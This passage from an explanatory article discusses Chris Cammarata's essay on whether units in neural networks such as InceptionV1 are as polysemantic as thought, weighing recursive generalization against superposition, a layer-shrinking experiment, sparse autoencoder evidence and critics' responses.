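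The percentage also depends on what counts as easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of language models, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative ends of a unit's range) have one main function, but he warns that the share changes with how weak an activation the researcher considers and with what counts as one thing. A person who has studied a network for months may also see connections that a newcomer would miss. In the comparison of nine networks, people who had never seen the units before found a ConvNeXt no easier to predict than InceptionV1. They saw older kinds of reference image, so the two results don't directly conflict. Running the same prediction test on the retrained network, with his new images, would make the claim much easier to assess.

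### Related meanings or a shortage of units

Cammarata prefers to ask why a unit's meaning is unclear rather than treat all polysemantic units alike. The table lists his five possible causes, as thezvi quotes them, with an example of each.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor tools | Optimised images show dogs for a unit that detects pose |
| Poor explanations | A list of cats and cars leaves out the V shape |
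| Poor learning | The original architecture produces messy late layers |
| Recursive generalization | A unit extends from one thing to related things |
| Superposition | A unit combines unrelated things that rarely appear together |

He thinks that most apparent polysemanticity left after fixing the first three comes from recursive generalization. A unit starts with one meaning and, during training, extends to related ones, which extend to others in turn. In 高's example, a unit that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to round things, to a dog in a field of flowers, and finally to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would find the combination arbitrary, but each step makes sense. Cammarata followed the least readable units he could find while retraining the original architecture, and reports that they spread to related meanings in this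 way.

A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so a plausible explanation made after training is weak evidence. The theory is easier to test during training. Each new thing the unit detects should be close to something it already detects, and a researcher could try to predict the order in which they appear. Under superposition, many combinations of unrelated features work almost equally well, so another training run would often produce different ones. If separately trained networks kept developing a unit for cats, cars and pool tables, a shared shape would be a better explanation than superposition.

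Unit 55 alone is not enough to decide between the two theories because both can explain it. Cats and cars can both have a pointed outline, and they seldom appear together. More useful cases would be a unit that responds to things that look alike but often appear together, which only generalization would explain, and a unit that responds to things that look unrelated and seldom appear together, which only the other theory would explain.

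According to 高, Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting mixed3b from 480 units to 10 and training the network from scratch. No connection lets information bypass this layer. All ten units were reportedly easy to interpret. One responded to curves and rings, combining the functions of the ten curve detectors for different orientations, and two responded to circles. The network had learned broader categories instead of packing unrelated features together.

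But superposition works well only when few features are active at once, and this layer probably had too many. If all 480 original features were active as often as curve detector 379 (11% of cases), about 53 would be active at a typical position. Ivanitskiy and colleagues derive a rough limit of d / log n active features, which means ten units could represent 480 features only when one or two were active together. A layer this crowded could be expected to merge or drop features, even if superposition is common in less crowded layers. A smaller reduction in width, in a layer with rarer features, would test the theory more fairly.

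The evidence from sparse autoencoders is also mixed. 高 reports that the directions an autoencoder found responded to a range several times as wide as the original units did, and takes this as a sign that the method may create the features it is meant to uncover. But Gorton's autoencoders separated some mixed early units into simpler parts. Cammarata's examples show that some units have been called polysemantic too quickly, but not that every useful feature has its own unit.

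### Responses to the essay

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. It comes from Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in making networks readable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026 and that a technical companion paper is still to come. HeadTopics, writing after the 30 October revision, reports that the findings remain unverified and have not been peer reviewed.

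Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the field's overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Under its revised description, unit 55 detects V shapes and responds especially strongly to those on cats and cars, so it could count as having one meaning or three.

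Cammarata anticipates part of this objection in a passage that thezvi quotes. He argues that a unit with two or three meanings is better understood as one unit with grouped meanings, since the network treats them as similar. Researchers can test this claim. If later layers use unit 55 in the same way for cats and cars, the grouping is real. If they mostly use other units to distinguish the two and then treat each differently, the V shape explains less of the computation.

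Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a unit does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. As Hindustan Times explains it, a unit for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another unit. HeadTopics reports his related argument that researchers need to explain how units connect into circuits. Even with a good label for every unit, they would still have to explain the 2.25 million weights between two layers of 500 units.

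*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises two harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. His criticism applies more to the sudden recognition of the V shape than to the retraining experiments, which other researchers could repeat. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure concerns systems far larger than InceptionV1. But his organisation's standard for an explanation, an accurate estimate of the network's loss derived from its mechanism, would be hard to meet even for a small image network with a clear label for every unit.

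Cammarata has accepted that some people took his claims too far, and that the news has limits and is not a full solution. He also considers it an open question how much combinations of units matter.
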